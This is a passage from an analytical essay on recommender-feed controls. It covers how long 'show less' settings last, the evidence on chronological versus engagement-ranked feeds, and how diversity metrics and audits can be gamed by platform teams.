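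Existing controls often resemble the subtraction. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains that clicking "Show less" on a post only temporarily lowers its score and the scores of similar posts. On Meta's Threads, users can write a public post telling the algorithm what they want, and the effect lasts three days, according to the headline of PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Two people who tried Bonsai complained that other platforms had kept showing them things they had asked to see less of, though another felt fully in control of Twitter's feed.

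One reason to let behaviour count is that people may forget an old instruction, or word it so broadly that it removes things they would want. They also enjoy recommendations based on their actual wants more than those based on their ideals. But watching a video is weak evidence that someone has changed her mind about a topic she deliberately excluded. Trattner notes that people also finish videos because they are frightened or want to check whether something is true.

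Trattner proposes that a pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a milder request to "show less" could adapt to behaviour if the platform makes that clear. The platform should also tell users what will fill the gap and still let them find the topic through search. This seems right, because a setting that lapses without notice gives users less control than they think they have. It would also be easy to test whether a removal lasts by excluding a topic from some accounts, having them watch a few related videos and recording whether the topic comes back. Such tests wouldn't help people who never open the settings, so a good default is still needed.

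### Turning personalised ranking off

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. It removes the conflict because it doesn't use predicted interest to rank posts. Trattner explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling users. Australia has been consulting on a bill that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off.

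Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warned at an Australian press briefing on 10 September 2026 that engagement can drop by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores "fall off a cliff" (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He also said companies, brands and publishers end up crowding out other posts.

Instagram earns its money from advertising, so it has an interest in opposing a law that reduces the time people spend there. Constantin argues that Mosseri is not really describing harm to users, since the bill's supporters want people to spend less time on the platform. That argument is fair for the engagement figure but not for satisfaction, which concerns users' experience.

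Brands that post often can also crowd out friends in a feed that shows the newest posts first. Suppose someone follows 20 friends who each post once a day and five brands that each post 12 times. Brands then supply 60 of the 80 posts, and the 20 newest include about five from friends. A simple rule can fix much of this without predicting engagement. If the feed shows at most two posts a day from each account, friends supply 20 of the 30 posts.

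Other evidence supports the direction of Mosseri's claim about engagement, though not necessarily its size. El Malki and colleagues cite company tests from 2020 in which partly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. They also cite a long-running Twitter holdout group on a chronological feed that saw about 38% fewer posts per day in 2021. Mosseri's 50% is an upper figure for a different measure, so it doesn't contradict these results.

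The evidence on satisfaction is less favourable to him. In the study by Milli and colleagues, Twitter users preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones by only a tiny margin, and for political tweets they preferred the newest. A study in *Nature* led by William Brady compared feeds on Bluesky during the eight weeks around the 2024 US election (Northwestern University, 2026). Engagement-based ranking increased political content and moral outrage. Users of a chronological feed and users of a ranking that varied how extreme the posts were both had a positive experience and saw less contentious content.

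Instagram is not much like Twitter or Bluesky, since people go there to look at photographs and videos and follow many brands, so Mosseri could be right about it. But "fall off a cliff" is not a measurement, and outsiders can't check the claim unless Meta publishes the scores.

Even a large average drop in satisfaction would be a weak argument against offering a choice. Suppose 20% of users gain one unit of satisfaction from a chronological feed and the other 80% lose one. In an experiment that assigns people to the feed at random, their average satisfaction will fall by 0.6. If people can choose, and know what suits them, only the 20% will switch, and the average across all users will rise by 0.2. Some people might switch because of a prompt and then regret it, so it should be easy to switch back.

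Ranking by engagement has alternatives besides a chronological feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on three platforms for six months, randomly assigning 9,386 desktop users to one of the five or to a control group. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between political camps. A chronological feed never suggests an account that the user doesn't already follow, so it works best as an option alongside a ranked feed.

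### Can a diversity score become the next target?

Goodhart's law presumably applies to diversity metrics as well as to clicks. A team that has to raise genre entropy could split "thriller" into "thriller" and "suspense". If a page's ten thrillers were divided evenly between the two labels, its entropy would rise from 0 to 1 bit, even though the films were the same.

The order of the films can also make a page seem more diverse than what users see. Suppose a page has five thrillers at the top and five films from five other genres below them. Counted by film, its genre entropy is 2.16. If 90% of users' attention goes to the top half, the entropy of what they look at is 0.70. Weighting each film by how often people see it removes this loophole, but not the first one.

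A poorly chosen metric can defeat its purpose even if no one tries to game it. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) points out that there is no agreed definition of diverse exposure to media. A service that values individual choice might aim for satisfied users who know their options, while one that values public debate might want people with opposing views to engage with each other. A third approach aims to make minority voices and controversial views more visible. The paper's suggested metrics for the individual-choice approach include session length and the number of likes. A company that adopted those as diversity metrics would in effect be optimising for engagement.

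Reachability scores can also be manipulated. The construction that makes every item reachable without changing any current prediction would raise the score to 100%, but users who rate films normally might notice no difference. An audit therefore needs to limit how many ratings a user may change and how far she may distort them.

These problems are a reason to use a diversity score as a guardrail instead of a target. A team that must keep entropy above a minimum has no reason to raise it further once the page passes, so it is less likely to reach extreme values where the score no longer reliably measures diversity. The team may still be tempted to cheat when a profitable change falls just short of the minimum.

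A check is hardest to game when a service can pass it only by giving users what the check is supposed to measure. An outside auditor could wait until engineers have finalised a ranking, choose films at random, and ask ordinary users to try to make those films appear on their pages within 20 actions. The engineers couldn't prepare for particular films, and relabelling genres wouldn't help. The auditor should use people's normal accounts, since a service might recognise test accounts and treat them differently. Testing whether a topic stays off users' pages after they exclude it is hard to game for the same reason.

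A long-running holdout group is hard to game because people are assigned to it at random and the result depends on whether they keep coming back. But people may return out of habit or because their friends are there, so retention can stay high while their options shrink. Companies could use quick scores for everyday decisions and run slower holdout tests a few times a year to check whether those scores are still reliable.
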